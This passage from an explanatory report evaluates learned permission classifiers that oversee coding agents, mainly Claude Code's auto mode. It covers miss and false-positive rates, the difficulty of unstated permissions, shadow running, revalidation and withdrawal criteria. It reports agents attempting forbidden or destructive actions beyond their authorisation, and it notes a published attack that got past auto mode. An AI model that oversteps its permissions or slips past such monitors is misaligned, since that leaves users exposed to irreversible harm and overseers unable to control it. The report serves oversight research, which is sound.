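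Without those edits, the classifier still missed 64 of 91 unsafe actions, or 70%. Ji and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to the types of cases tested. Anthropic's sample came from ordinary work in which an agent had gone too far, while theirs deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The two figures are therefore compatible, and neither is the miss rate for all uses.

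In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later explained why these cases are so hard. They ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three coding agents. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions, OpenAI Codex's equivalent missed 78 of 84, and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35. Of all 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the results of earlier commands, so no overseer, however capable, could have known those rules.

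Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating whose items the agent could change and in which part of the system. On the same actions, Claude Code's classifier missed 2 of 24, and its false positives fell from 42% to 2%. When the agents repeated all the tasks with these sentences, none attempted a forbidden action. A user who states the limits clearly therefore helps both the agent and its overseer. But the researchers took their sentences from the answer key, and real users would forget some of the rules.

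Even with those rules missing, the classifier should have blocked many of these actions, because the request was vague and Anthropic's design treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It blocked only 46% of the forbidden actions and 37% of the permitted ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A command can be dangerous even when the user asked for it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a deployment tool that also overwrote source code and a database update that also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed both. The paper's alternative first runs each command in an isolated copy and gives the approver a short report of its effects. With these reports, the approver blocked both commands. The trial run added about half a second to each command that the approver allowed. The delay seems well worth it for commands whose effects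 are hard to predict, though a malicious program might behave differently in a copy.

Together, the tests give very different miss rates for auto mode:

| Dangerous cases | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks, March | 5.7% |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| 52 real cases at Anthropic, March | 17% |
| 24 forbidden actions after ambiguous requests, newer version | 42% to 67% |
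| 142 forbidden actions after ambiguous requests, April | 81% |

The range for the newer version comes from three runs on the same 24 actions, which produced 10, 13 and 16 misses. A single run on so few cases can therefore mislead even if the cases are well chosen.

The classifier is good at recognising commands that look dangerous but poor at working out unstated permissions. Nobody has measured how people would do on the ambiguous tasks, though they might do better than people did in Anthropic's study, because a user often knows which jobs belong to a colleague. The evidence for the handover is therefore strong for obviously dangerous commands but weak for ambiguous ones.

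### Perfect safety or an improvement on the present guard

Requiring a learned overseer to do better than the existing guard is usually more sensible than requiring it to be perfect. No finite test can prove a miss rate of zero, so developers who required perfection could never hand over, and the existing guard would keep making mistakes. In Anthropic's study, waiting for a perfect classifier would have meant keeping reviewers who missed 86% of the dangerous commands.

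The Duke Institute for Health Innovation uses this kind of standard for clinical models. According to *Accelerating health system innovation*, its staff set targets relative to existing practice before they develop a model. Setting them in advance stops a developer from looking for a comparison that favors the finished model.

Proving that the overseer is better than the present guard can also take far fewer cases than proving that the overseer's miss rate is below 1%, which takes about 300 dangerous cases without a miss. Suppose the two judge the same dangerous actions and disagree about 10 of them, and the overseer is right in 9. If they were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the overseer would happen only about 1% of the time. Shadow running suits this comparison because both guards judge the same cases.

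A learned overseer has to be compared with the guard people actually use. Even a mediocre classifier is an improvement for someone who has switched off every approval prompt, but it may be worse than an engineer who studies each command before it reaches a live database. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to such systems.

A better catch rate can also lead to more harm if people respond by letting the agent do much more. In the study, people missed 86.4% of dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11%, so if the agent attempted about eight times as many dangerous commands, the classifier would let through as many as people did. Users at business customers that adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. That is far less than an eightfold increase, but the number of commands could grow faster as agents work alone for longer.

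Human reviewers make different mistakes, but everyone who uses the same classifier shares its weaknesses, so an attacker who finds one gap can use it against all of them. Outperforming human reviewers on average is therefore not enough when the harm is irreversible. Such harms need fixed limits that do not depend on the classifier's judgement. For example, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists actions that no mode approves automatically, such as deleting certain critical folders, and companies can add rules that block an action in every mode.

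### What should reopen the decision

A handover is justified only for the conditions in which the developer tested the overseer. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends considering revalidation after any change to a system's models, instructions or permissions.

Replacing an overseer's model can change the overseer's behaviour, even if the new model is more capable. When Yang and colleagues replaced the model in Claude Code's classifier with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, misses on the 24 forbidden actions fell from 10 to 1. But the new model had refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false positives rose from 23 to 134. A developer who looked only at misses would have mistaken a malfunction for a large improvement, as with the kidney classifier that flagged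 everything.

The classifier should go back to shadow running when its own model changes, and also when the agent's model changes, because a different agent makes different mistakes. The previous version of the classifier continues to guard the agent in the meantime.

The environment can change even when the models do not, as it did when the hospital's image format changed. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps, although the safety figures it had published were for Claude Code. An assistant that handles email or documents faces different dangers than one that edits code, so those apps need their own tests. Anthropic says it used its earlier findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, which helps but cannot replace those tests.

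New attacks are the hardest change to anticipate. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that on 26 August, less than two weeks after the default changed, a security researcher published an attack on auto mode that worked in three of five runs. Five runs are too few to give a precise success rate, but they show that an attack outside the earlier test set can work.

A developer should decide in advance what would lead it to withdraw the overseer. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's health, recommends suspending a system when its required inputs are missing or its performance falls outside preset limits. A developer could withdraw an overseer of coding agents if its miss rate on fresh red-team cases exceeds a set maximum, or if any miss causes irreversible harm.

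Auto mode returns to manual approval after 3 or 20 blocks, which is a useful automatic limit for a single session. With false positives at 0.4%, a harmless session would reach 20 blocks only after about 5,000 actions on average, so a session that gets there much sooner probably has a real problem. But the rule counts only blocks, so an agent whose dangerous actions all get past the classifier would never trigger it. To find misses, someone has to check a sample of the actions the classifier allowed, investigate incidents and repeat the red-teaming.

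Small checks can easily miss a decline in an overseer's performance. Suppose the accepted miss rate is 10%, and each month the developer tests the overseer on 50 new dangerous cases. To avoid frequent false alarms, the developer suspends the overseer only after 10 or more misses. An overseer that still misses 10% would fail this check about 2% of the time. If the miss rate doubled to 20%, each monthly check would have only about a 56% chance of detecting it. Combining results over several months would help, as would testing more cases after a major change.

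Withdrawing the overseer protects people only if a working guard can replace it. Returning to manual approval means relying on human reviewers, who missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. They might pay more attention if they saw only a few requests, but the study did not test this. For serious faults, the developer should also be able to restrict the agent's permissions, move it to an isolated environment or stop it.
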